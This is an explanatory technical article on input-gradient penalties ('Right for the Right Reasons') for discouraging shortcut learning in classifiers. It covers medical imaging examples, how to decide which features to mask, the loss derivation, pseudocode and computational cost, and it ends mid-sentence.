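# Training with input-gradient penalties to make models right for the right reasons

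## Background: shortcuts, input gradients and human annotations

Input-gradient penalties train classifiers, chiefly neural networks, to ignore parts of the input that a person has judged irrelevant. A classifier can reach high accuracy on its training data by using something that merely accompanies the right answer there, such as a coloured patch beside one kind of skin lesion. To discourage this, someone marks the irrelevant region in each training example, and the training procedure penalises the model's sensitivity to small changes inside that region. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced the method, usually called RRR.

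### A classifier that recognized the hospital

Pneumonia screening is a realistic example of the problem. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai scans (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random positive scan above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from the same two systems, but only 0.815 on scans from a third system, in Indiana.

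Much of the higher figure probably came from identifying which hospital took the scan. Ranking every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, with no information about the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test data. Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify the source from the image, and it was right on 99.95% of the NIH scans. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. When the pneumonia network ranked scans from one hospital system at a time, so that identifying the hospital could not help, its AUC dropped to 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

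That evidence is circumstantial, and Indiana contributed only 39 positive scans, so Zech and colleagues' next experiment matters more. They drew 10,000 patients from each of the two systems, kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test data and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, so that the hospital strongly predicted disease, the score rose to 0.899 on the pooled data and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

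This is called shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. A *shortcut feature*, such as the token in the X-ray case, is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model. A *core feature*, such as the appearance of the lungs, is relevant to the label wherever the model is used.

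(The token was not the only shortcut, which will matter later. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Blotting out the token would have left the hospital readable from most of the rest of the picture.)

### Why held-out data from the same source cannot reveal a shortcut

Machine-learning practitioners normally split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. This catches overfitting, where a model memorizes peculiarities of the training examples that do not recur in the test examples. It misses shortcuts because they appear in both parts. If Mount Sinai's tokens are associated with pneumonia in the training part, they will be in the test part too, so relying on them improves a model's accuracy on both.

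In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network scored well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the shapes changed position. Sorting by shape, position or number of white pixels would have worked on the original data, so testing on more of that data could not reveal which rule the network had learned.

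Testing on data from elsewhere can reveal some shortcuts, but not all. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied classifiers whose COVID-positive and COVID-negative X-rays came from different collections. The classifiers lost half their predictive performance on scans from new hospitals, and pasting the left-right marker from a positive image into a negative one raised the predicted odds of disease. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that some of the remaining performance may depend on shortcuts. Networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam equally well in both datasets, and if either correlates with the disease at both sites, a model that uses it will still pass the external test.

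The usual training objective does nothing to discourage any of this. *Empirical risk minimization*, or ERM, is ordinary training on the prediction loss alone. It picks the parameters θ that minimize the average loss ℓ over the N training examples:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell(\theta; x_n, y_n)$$

The formula includes inputs x and labels y, but not which features should connect them. Examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer do penalize it, but only in proportion to their number, and there may be very few.

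### Two ways to measure the damage

Most of the experiments on explanation penalties report one of two test measures, and both require the experimenter to know what the shortcut is.

*Worst-group accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the group of examples where it is least accurate. Groups can be defined by label alone or, more informatively, by each combination of label and shortcut. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The smallest of the four resulting groups, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. Their ERM network classified every training image correctly. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group.

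ERM is the usual baseline, but its results vary between papers. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that ERM on the same dataset reaches 98.1% on average and 74.9% in the worst group. The 15-point gap between two versions of ordinary training is as large as many of the improvements reported in this area, so a gain over ERM is only convincing when the same people trained both models with the same care.

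A *decorrelated test set* is test data in which the shortcut feature is no longer correlated with the label. Ross and colleagues made one for Decoy MNIST, their version of the standard MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Each image has a small grey square in a randomly chosen corner. The shade of the square encodes the digit exactly in the training images but is random in the test images. Their network scored 96% on the ordinary MNIST test set. With the squares added, it scored 99.6% in training and 55% in testing. The digits had not changed, so the squares must account for the drop.

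### The input gradient

Penalizing a model for using a feature requires a measure of how much the model uses it. RRR bases this measure on the *input gradient*, the derivative of a model output with respect to each input value.

A linear model with two features shows what this is:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

The derivative of f with respect to x₁ is w₁, and with respect to x₂ it is w₂, so the input gradient is the same pair of weights for every input. In a neural network the gradient varies with the input, but backpropagation, which already computes derivatives for training, can compute it in one extra backward pass. The gradient has the same shape as the input. For an image it has one value per pixel and colour channel, so overlaying it on the image shows where the model is sensitive.

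The input gradient measures only sensitivity, which is how fast the output would change if a feature moved slightly from its present value. This can differ greatly from how much the feature contributed to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts a person's capital from two investments, 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is about ten times as large for the second investment, which is useful to know when deciding where to put the next dollar. But if the person has $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes more to the total, $105,000 compared with $10,000.

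For a curved function, the output's sensitivity to a feature can differ completely from that feature's contribution to the output. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) considers the sine of one feature plus the cosine of another, at the point where both features are zero. The gradient is 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, although the cosine term supplies the whole output. Sensitivity is also measured in units of output per unit of input, whereas contribution is measured in units of output.

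Papers often use *attribution* for both. Here it means a score, computed by any method, for how much each input feature mattered to a prediction. The input gradient is one such method.

### Penalties on every gradient, and marks on the evidence

The 2017 method combines input-gradient penalties with human annotations, which two older lines of work had used separately.

Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun published the first in 1992 under the name double backpropagation. They added to the usual error E a penalty on the squared size of its derivative with respect to the input:

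$$E + \lambda \left\lVert \frac{\partial E}{\partial x} \right\rVert^2$$

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty was meant to improve generalization, because a model whose error hardly changes when an input is slightly altered should do better on examples that differ slightly from its training examples. *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights* compares this with weight decay, an older method that penalizes the size of the model's parameters. In a linear model the two have the same effect, because the weights are the gradient. In a nonlinear model, large weights do not always mean large derivatives, and double backpropagation penalizes the derivatives directly. However, it treats every input feature alike, so it cannot distinguish a shortcut feature from a core one.

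The use of human annotations came from text classification. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) classified film reviews as positive or negative. One of them highlighted the phrases that justified each label in 1,800 reviews, with an average of between eight and nine phrases per review. They called these phrases *rationales*.

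Zaidan and colleagues deleted a rationale from its review and kept the remainder as a "contrast" document. Training then required the classifier, a linear support vector machine, to be less confident about the contrast document than about the original by some minimum margin. In a linear classifier, deleting a phrase lowers the score by exactly that phrase's contribution, so the constraint requires the highlighted words to contribute at least a certain amount to the decision. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Rationales on only half of those reviews gave 91.7%, so most of the gain came from the first half of the annotations. In a timing study, three of the four annotators took roughly twice as long, or a little more, when they marked rationales as well as labels.

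Zaidan and colleagues noticed that evidence is harder to delete from images than from text. Suppose an annotator marks the crossing lines in the middle of a handwritten 8 as what distinguishes it from a 0. Painting those pixels white or black creates new shapes that the classifier may respond to. An input gradient avoids this problem because computing it does not require deciding what the image would look like with a piece missing.

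### The combination in 2017

Ross and colleagues cite both lines of work and combine them in their method. A person supplies a *mask*, an array of the same shape as the input, with a 1 for each irrelevant feature and a 0 for each feature the model may use. The method adds a term to the training loss that grows with the squared input gradient at the positions marked 1. This term is an example of an *explanation penalty*, which is any loss term that penalizes attribution of a model's prediction to masked features. For Decoy MNIST, the mask would be 1 over the grey square and 0 over the digit.

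A mask of all 0s gives ordinary training, and a mask of all 1s gives a uniform penalty much like Drucker and LeCun's. The new cases are masks that mix 0s and 1s, which supply information that the labels do not.

In 2007, Zaidan's annotators highlighted the evidence, while the masks in RRR, from 2017, mark what is *not* evidence. Ross and colleagues made this change because the target gradient for an irrelevant feature is zero, whereas the right gradient for a relevant feature is hard to specify. It should be small when the model is already confident in its answer, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be otherwise. They also chose to penalize gradients on the masked features rather than delete those features, because human marks may be imprecise.

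*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2018), a paper from the same group that is easy to confuse with this one, penalized input gradients everywhere, with no mask. It aimed to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a model. On three image datasets of digits and letters, it found that networks trained with the uniform penalty resisted adversarial examples built to fool other networks better than undefended networks did. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) treats both penalties as forms of "explanation regularization", and they are mathematically similar. But the uniform penalty uses no human judgement about what is irrelevant, and its success against adversarial examples is not evidence that a model has stopped using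 a shortcut.

The masked penalty relies on an inference stated by Ross and colleagues that if an explanation faithfully describes how a model behaves, then constraining the explanation should constrain the behaviour. This is certain in the two-feature linear model, because the gradient for x₂ is the weight w₂, and once training has pushed it to zero, x₂ has no effect on any prediction. In a neural network, the penalty acts on gradients only at the training examples, and the output can still depend on a feature whose gradient is zero at those points. A small gradient inside the mask therefore shows that the penalty achieved its direct objective, but a separate test, such as evaluation on a decorrelated test set, is needed to find out whether the model has stopped using the feature.

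## Deciding which features to forbid

A mask adds a person's opinion to the training data, and the penalty enforces it even where the masked features would have improved the model's predictions. There are good arguments for and against this, and whether it is wise depends on how well people know which features count as evidence.

### When several rules fit the same data

The main argument for human judgement is that the data often don't determine which rule a model should learn. Ross and colleagues built a small example from 5-by-5-pixel images in two classes. In one class, the four corner pixels share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In the other class, neither is true. A network can classify these images perfectly by checking either the corners or the top row, and more images of the same kind would not favour either rule. The network learned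 the corner rule every time, from different random starting points. With the corners masked, it learned the top-row rule.

The corner rule resulted from the network's design and the way training searches for a solution, not from anyone's decision. Neither contains information about where people will use the model. Masking nothing is therefore not neutral, because it lets the design and the training method determine which rule the model learns.

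Ross and colleagues also suggest a procedure for cases where nobody knows the right rule in advance. They train a model, mask the features where its gradients are largest, train again, and repeat until accuracy collapses. An expert then chooses among the resulting models, so the procedure still relies on human judgement, but the expert judges trained models instead of raw inputs. On the toy images, the first two rounds found the two rules and the third did no better than guessing.

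### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project in the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system, whose rules people could read, had learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

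Asthmatic patients with pneumonia really did die less often than other pneumonia patients. The doctors' explanation was that hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well enough to produce this difference. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* presents this explanation as probable, not as a measured result, and Caruana (2017) adds that asthmatics tend to seek care sooner. A model that used this pattern to decide on admissions could send asthmatics home without the treatment that had kept them alive.

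Testing on more records from the same hospitals would not expose the problem, because asthmatics survive in those records too. The correction had to come from medical knowledge, because collecting better data would require unethically withholding treatment from asthmatics to see how many die without it.

The project rejected the neural networks because they might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. The asthma pattern itself could have been fixed in several ways. But pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and so looked safe to send home. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more readable model to the records of 14,199 patients. It learned the asthma pattern again, and also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, which they suspect has the same cause. Like any other repair here, a mask can only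 address a problem that somebody has found.

Ross and colleagues cite this case as a motivation for their work, though a mask would only partly fix it. Asthma does matter to pneumonia risk, but the learned effect has the wrong sign for admission decisions. Pushing the gradient to zero would make the model treat asthmatics like otherwise similar patients, even though, without hospital care, their risk is much higher. Caruana and colleagues describe repairing a readable model by either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. RRR can only approximate the deletion.

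Caruana (2022) notes that the original model is a good one for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under the care that patients currently receive. Whether asthma is a shortcut feature therefore depends on how the model is used as well as on the data.

### Predictive patterns that people do not perceive

The best argument against human constraints is that models can find real evidence that people miss. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they picked a target class and altered the pixels very slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then changed the label to match, so a picture that still looked exactly like a dog might be labelled "cat".

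They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It scored 63.3% when the target classes were random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every picture of a given class received the same new label, so the visible content was consistently matched with a wrong answer, and the network still scored 43.7%. The network should have learned nothing useful from meaningless noise, so the slight alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and help to predict their class.

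*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) concludes from such results that these patterns are useful for prediction and not just overfitting. Ilyas and colleagues warn that constraining explanations may hide features that are predictive for the model. They still conclude that training models to be both robust and interpretable will require human priors.

The argument from usefulness has a gap, however, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so a shortcut would pass that test too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, used a stricter test. They made images that contained only the imperceptible features, or only the perceptible ones, and trained networks on them with four methods, three of which learn from images without labels. They then compared each network's accuracy with what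 the same method achieved on full images. In the worst of the four, networks trained on the perceptible features reached 79.1% of the full-image accuracy on CIFAR-10, and those trained on the imperceptible features reached 30.7%. Li and colleagues conclude that the imperceptible features are closer to shortcuts that suit one kind of training.

This doesn't settle the matter, because a pattern could reliably predict a label even if a method without labels has little reason to learn it. Whoever is right, annotators face the same practical problem, because a mask marks a region rather than a pattern. If an annotator masks everything around a skin lesion, the model loses any useful imperceptible pattern in the surrounding skin but can still use every imperceptible pattern inside the lesion, good or bad.

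An image's background can be legitimate evidence. Ducks spend much of their time on water, so in photos from a lakeside camera, water is a fair clue to the kind of bird. It is a bad clue in the Waterbirds benchmark only because the backgrounds there are artificial.

### How reliable are human marks?

*On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) distinguishes emulation tasks, where the labels are human judgements, such as whether a review is positive, from discovery tasks, where the labels come from events in the world, such as whether a treatment worked. People have much more authority over what counts as evidence in an emulation task, because the label is their own judgement. In a discovery task, the relevant pattern may be one that no annotator knows about.

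Even in emulation tasks, annotators can mark different things without making a mistake. Tan compares the instructions from two projects on sentiment in reviews. Zaidan and colleagues asked for the most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film, while a later project asked for all words that reflect the sentiment. A mask built from the unmarked words would forbid many words under the first instruction that it would allow under the second. Tan also draws on psychology to argue that people can often judge correctly without being able to explain why. For example, most drivers know that turning the key starts the car, but few can say how. Both arguments give reason to expect annotators to disagree, but Tan does not measure how much.

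Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, measured how much of the evidence human marks contain. They deleted the marked words from texts in six datasets and recorded how much confidence RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, lost in its original answer. If the marks contained all the evidence, confidence should have collapsed, but it fell by an average of only 0.3 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is partly because a model may have a default answer that needs no evidence, and because some projects never asked annotators to mark everything. But annotators also missed evidence. In one abusive Wikipedia comment, the annotator marked one personal attack and left another unmarked.

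Models that saw only the marked words did better than models that saw the full text on four of the six datasets. The marks helped most with checking facts, answering questions about a passage and classifying full-length film reviews, and least with short review snippets and personal attacks.

Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, looked more closely at the question-answering dataset, MultiRC. Showing an already trained model only the human rationale raised its accuracy from 68% to 74%. But the model answered wrongly from 26% of the rationales. It would have answered about a quarter of those correctly from the full text, so roughly 7% of all the rationales turned a right answer into a wrong one.

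Their next test, in which they removed words from the rationales at random or added irrelevant ones, is more useful for deciding what to mask. Removing about 40% of the rationale eliminated its advantage over the full text, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less damage. Leaving a word out of a rationale corresponds to masking real evidence, so when an annotator is unsure about a feature, it is usually safer to leave it unmasked.

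Good annotations do not guarantee better training. Carton, Kanoria and Tan report that earlier ways of training on rationales, including gradient penalties, had generally failed to raise accuracy significantly. Their own methods gained 3% on MultiRC and only 0.4% on another dataset. These results are discouraging if the aim is higher accuracy on ordinary test data, but RRR is meant for data where the shortcut no longer works, and ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to performance there.

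### How the association arose

Looking at a feature cannot settle whether a model should ignore it. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, argue that the answer depends on how the data came about. Let Z be some property that an analyst wants to rule out, such as the sentiment of a product review. Let X(z) be the review as it would have been if Z had the value z and nothing else had been different. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

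$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

RRR pursues a local version of this, for very small changes to the masked features.

Suppose a model predicts from a review's text whether readers will vote it helpful. Books might attract both happier reviews and more helpful votes than other products. This link between sentiment and helpfulness comes from the mix of products, so it will weaken on a site that sells few books. But enthusiasm may also lead people to write longer, more detailed reviews, which are more helpful on any site. A model that is invariant to sentiment can use neither link, because sentiment affects a review's length as well as its tone.

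Veitch and colleagues prove that making a model invariant to a factor Z can discard information that is useful everywhere. Under some further conditions, they show that invariance loses no useful information in the *purely spurious* case, where the part of the input that Z does not affect already contains everything relevant to the label. Whether an association counts as spurious is, in their words, "a problem-specific judgement".

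The direction of causation also affects how an invariant model's predictions relate to Z. A review's text causes its helpfulness votes, but if the task is to predict whether the product is clothing, the label causes the text. When the text causes the label and some common cause links Z to the label, an invariant model's predictions are independent of Z across all examples. When the label causes the text, its predictions are independent of Z among examples with the same label.

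Veitch and colleagues trained classifiers on Amazon reviews with a penalty for each kind of independence, then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the test reviews. The penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions more stable. On the clothing task, the mismatched penalty made the model *more* sensitive to the swaps.

An invariant model may use only the parts of the input that Z does not affect. In the X-ray case, a mask over the metal token would not ensure this, because the hospital affects the image well beyond the token.

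The asthma case falls outside this analysis because Veitch and colleagues assume that causal relationships stay the same between training and use, and that only non-causal associations change. Asthma led to intensive care, which prevented deaths, so its association with survival was causal. That association would no longer hold once the model was used, because using the model would change who received the care.

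### Hiding race from a model of reoffending

Veitch and colleagues note that when Z is a protected attribute such as race, the two kinds of independence are familiar definitions of fairness. Independence across all examples is demographic parity, and independence among examples with the same label is equalized odds. Hiding race from a model does not necessarily achieve either.

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, tried this on COMPAS, a dataset about American defendants, by predicting whether a person would commit another crime within two years. Their "wrongful conviction rate" was the share of people who did not reoffend but were recommended for incarceration. They trained one network normally and one without the race feature. They trained a third with CDEP, a penalty on the computed contribution of chosen features. CDEP is usually used to make features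 less important, but they used it to make the network give more importance to race and its interactions with other features.

| Network | Test accuracy | Rate for black defendants | Rate for white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.8% | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Race hidden | 68.5% | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| More importance to race (CDEP) | 68.8% | 0.39 | 0.20 |

Removing the race feature barely helped. Rieger and colleagues explain that other features, such as age, are distributed differently among black and white defendants, so a network without the race feature still treats the groups differently. A network that is given race can learn that the same age or record means something different in each group.

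The improvement is modest. The results are averages over five runs, with a spread of 0.04 for the CDEP network's rate among black defendants. That rate is still almost twice the rate for white defendants, and the gap between the groups was 0.21 with race hidden and 0.19 with CDEP. Accuracy hardly changed while wrongful recommendations fell in both groups, so the CDEP network must have missed more of the people who did reoffend. Requiring a higher predicted risk before recommending incarceration might have had a similar effect, but the experiment did not test this. Still, the experiment is good evidence that hiding group membership from a model does not necessarily make it fair to that group.

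### Why mark what is irrelevant, and why only softly

Ross and colleagues preferred to mark irrelevant features partly because the gradients for those features have a clear target of zero. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, add two reasons. First, the relevant part of an image is usually much smaller than the irrelevant part, so it is easier to point to something clearly irrelevant than to outline exactly what matters. Second, rewarding a model for using the right region does not stop it from also using the wrong one. For example, a network can be sensitive to both a lesion and the coloured patch beside it.

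Ross and colleagues also let the mask differ between examples, because a feature may matter in some but not in others. For instance, the pixels that show a patch in one photograph may show the lesion in another.

A linear model shows what Ross and colleagues gained by penalizing masked features instead of deleting them. Suppose the only feature, x₁, is masked, it has correlation ρ with the label, and both have a variance of 1. Minimizing the average squared error plus a penalty λw₁² gives the weight

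$$w_1 = \frac{\rho}{1+\lambda}$$

The penalty shrinks the weight but never removes it entirely. If we add an unmasked feature x₂ that always equals x₁, the best solution becomes w₁ = 0 and w₂ = ρ for any λ above zero. Even a weak penalty therefore makes the model drop a masked feature if the same information is available elsewhere, as with the two rules in the toy images. If the masked feature contains information that no other feature does, the model keeps using it to some extent until λ is very large.

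A soft penalty protects real evidence that someone masked by mistake, but it also protects a strong shortcut, because how much a given penalty suppresses a feature depends only on how well that feature predicts the training labels. A penalty strong enough to suppress the shortcut will also suppress wrongly masked evidence that is no more predictive, so the mask needs careful choice even when the penalty is soft.

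### Questions to ask about a feature

1. Will the feature still go with the label where people will use the model, and will using the model change that? If the association will hold, as it does for an insurer predicting deaths under current care, there is little reason to mask it on grounds of accuracy.

2. What produced the association? Rieger and colleagues noticed that rulers appear in roughly 13% of the cancerous skin images in their data and 5% of the benign ones, because doctors who have diagnosed cancer often want to show the lesion's size. The ruler records a doctor's conclusion, so a model meant to help reach that conclusion should not depend on it.

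3. Does the feature also affect something that is useful everywhere, as sentiment may affect the detail in a review? If so, mask only the part that will stop being useful, or accept the loss.

4. Is zero the right amount of influence? For asthma, the right influence on an admission decision is positive, and a mask cannot express that.

5. Can the model recover the feature from the rest of the input? If it can, as with race in COMPAS or the hospital in an X-ray, a mask over the obvious part will not be enough.

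6. Are the labels human judgements or events in the world? If they are events, "I can't see why this would matter" is a weak reason to mask something, and a known fault in how the data were collected is a much stronger one.

7. Would other competent annotators, given the same instructions, mask the same thing? If not, leave it free until a test shows that the model's use of it does harm.

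## The gradient penalty, step by step

RRR changes ordinary training in one place, the loss function. Suppose there are N training examples and K classes. Let ŷ_nk be the probability that the network gives to class k on example n, let c_n be the example's true class, and let A_n be its mask. The symbol ⊙ stands for feature-by-feature multiplication. Ross and colleagues choose the network's parameters θ to minimize

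$$L(\theta) = \underbrace{-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log \hat{y}_{n,c_n}}_{\text{right answers}} + \underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert A_n\odot\nabla_x s_n\rVert^2}_{\text{right reasons}} + \underbrace{\lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert^2}_{\text{weight decay}}, \qquad s_n=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\hat{y}_{nk}$$

The "right answers" term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. For each example, it equals minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the true class, so it is 0.69 when that probability is 50% and 0.01 when it is 99%. Ross and colleagues used weak weight decay, with λ₂ = 0.0001.

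The explanation penalty, or "right reasons" term, starts with the sum of the log probabilities of all the classes for one example. Differentiating that sum with respect to every input feature gives a gradient, and multiplying the gradient by the mask keeps only the entries for the marked features. The penalty is the sum of the squares of those entries. An example with an empty mask adds nothing to this penalty, so annotated and unannotated examples can share a training set.

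### Which output to differentiate

The penalty differentiates the sum of log probabilities, and this choice has a large effect. Ross and colleagues report that log probabilities worked better than plain probabilities. They also tried using only the log probability of the predicted class, which worked about as well but was slightly less stable, perhaps because the gradient can jump when the predicted class changes.

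A two-class example makes the difference concrete. A network computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each class and then converts the logits into probabilities. With two classes only the difference between the logits matters. If u is the true class's logit minus the other one, the probability of the true class is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Suppose u consists of 2x_s, where x_s is the shortcut feature, plus other terms that do not involve x_s. The network then relies on the shortcut equally for every input, because raising x_s by 1 always adds 2 to u. The derivative of p with respect to u is p(1 − p), so the chain rule gives

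$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_s}\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big] = 2(1-2p)$$

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_s}\log p = 2(1-p) \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial x_s} = 2p(1-p)$$

The table lists the size of each gradient, ignoring its sign, as the network becomes more confident in the right answer.

| Output differentiated | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of both log probabilities (RRR) | 0 | 1.6 | 1.96 |
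| Log probability of the true class | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Probability of the true class | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The shortcut has a weight of 2 in every cell, but a penalty on the true class's log probability almost disappears once the network is confident. The penalty squares the gradient, so it falls from 1 to 0.0004 as p rises from 0.5 to 0.99. Training can therefore remove most of the penalty by making the network more confident in the training labels, which cross-entropy rewards anyway, without making it rely less on the shortcut. A penalty on the probability itself has the same weakness. The RRR penalty instead grows towards its full strength as confidence rises, which matters because a trained network is confident about most of its training examples.

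The summed version has a blind spot at the other end. At p = 0.5 it is zero, because the shortcut raises one log probability exactly as fast as it lowers the other. With K classes and logits z_k, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x \sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\hat{y}_k = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(1-K\hat{y}_k)\,\nabla_x z_k$$

The penalty is zero whenever all the classes are equally likely, however strongly the logits depend on the shortcut. Cross-entropy normally pushes the network away from equal probabilities, but a very large λ₁ can hold it there. In the two-class example, the gradient of the logit difference u is 2 at every level of confidence, so penalizing that gradient instead would avoid both problems.

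What small gradients inside the mask show about a model depends on which output the gradients are taken from, because a tiny gradient of the predicted probability may only mean that the model is sure of its answer.

RRR also differs from double backpropagation in which output's gradient it penalizes. Double backpropagation penalizes the gradient of the loss. With cross-entropy, the loss is minus the log probability of the true class, so the penalty shrinks as the model grows confident in that class.

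The same arithmetic shows why RRR only shrinks gradients on irrelevant features and sets no target for relevant ones. Suppose the weight of 2 belonged to a relevant feature, such as the shape of a skin lesion. The gradient of the true class's log probability would still fall from 1.0 to 0.02 as the network grew confident, even though the network was using the right feature. A rule requiring a gradient of at least 0.5 would penalize every correct answer given with more than 75% confidence.

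### One training step

Networks train on small batches of examples. For each batch, the procedure is:

```
z     = network(x)                         # logits
logp  = log_softmax(z)                     # log probabilities
right_answers = -sum(y * logp)             # y: 1 for the true class, else 0

s     = sum(logp)                          # over all classes and examples
g     = derivative of s with respect to x  # first differentiation
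right_reasons = sum((A * g)^2)

loss  = right_answers + lambda1 * right_reasons
                      + lambda2 * sum(theta^2)
step  = derivative of loss with respect to theta   # second differentiation
theta = optimizer_update(theta, step)
```

Summing s over the batch and differentiating once gives the correct gradient for every example, as long as each example's probabilities depend only on its own input. Batch normalization layers break this assumption during training because they rescale each example using statistics from the whole batch.

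The second differentiation has to pass through g, so the software must record how it computed g. In PyTorch, the option `create_graph=True` turns this on. If the code keeps only the record of the forward pass, the software treats g as a constant. The penalty then still appears in the logged loss but has no effect on the parameters.

The second differentiation still works in networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so they have no curvature with respect to the input almost anywhere. But training depends on how the input gradient changes with the *weights*. Within one linear piece, the gradient of a logit is a sum of products of weights, so changing the weights changes the gradient. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) works this out in general. The penalty jumps when a unit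 switches on or off, but averaging over a batch smooths the jumps enough for training to proceed.

### What the second differentiation costs

Etmann describes the penalized network as an extended network of twice the depth, consisting of the original forward pass followed by the original backward pass. Training has to backpropagate through both. Etmann counts the matrix multiplications and convolutions that carry signals between layers, since these take most of the time. For a network with L layers, ordinary training needs 2L − 1 of these operations, and a penalty like RRR's raises this to 5L − 2. With four layers, the count rises from 7 to 18. Penalizing the gradient of the loss itself takes 4L − 1, or 15 with four layers, because the two differentiations can share some results, but this penalty weakens as the model becomes more confident.

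Adding up the log probabilities before differentiating also saves a lot of computation. Penalizing each class's gradient separately would prevent the classes' contributions from cancelling, as they do when summed at p = 0.5, but it requires a separate backward pass for each class. By Etmann's formula, ten classes and four layers would need 117 operations, and a faster algorithm for ReLU networks reduces the penalty's computation by at most about a third.

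Measurements agree well with these counts. Rieger and colleagues timed a four-layer network on Decoy MNIST. One pass through the training data took 4.7 seconds without a penalty and 11.2 seconds with RRR, about 2.4 times as long. Peak memory rose from 0.027 to 0.046 gigabytes.

Those amounts are trivial, but the same ratios can be a serious obstacle for a large network. When Rieger and colleagues applied RRR to VGG16, a much larger image classifier, memory limited them to 16 images per batch. The loss overflowed at learning rates above 0.00001, and the researchers could not search widely for better settings. Freezing the early layers of a pretrained network, a common way to save time, helps less with RRR than with other methods because the gradient must still pass through the frozen layers to reach the input.

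An approximation can avoid differentiating twice. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, compute the gradient once to find the direction in which the loss rises fastest. They then move the input a short distance in that direction and measure how much the loss changes. They used this to penalize the gradient over the whole image, but it adapts easily to a mask. For one example with mask A and summed log probabilities s, and a small step h,

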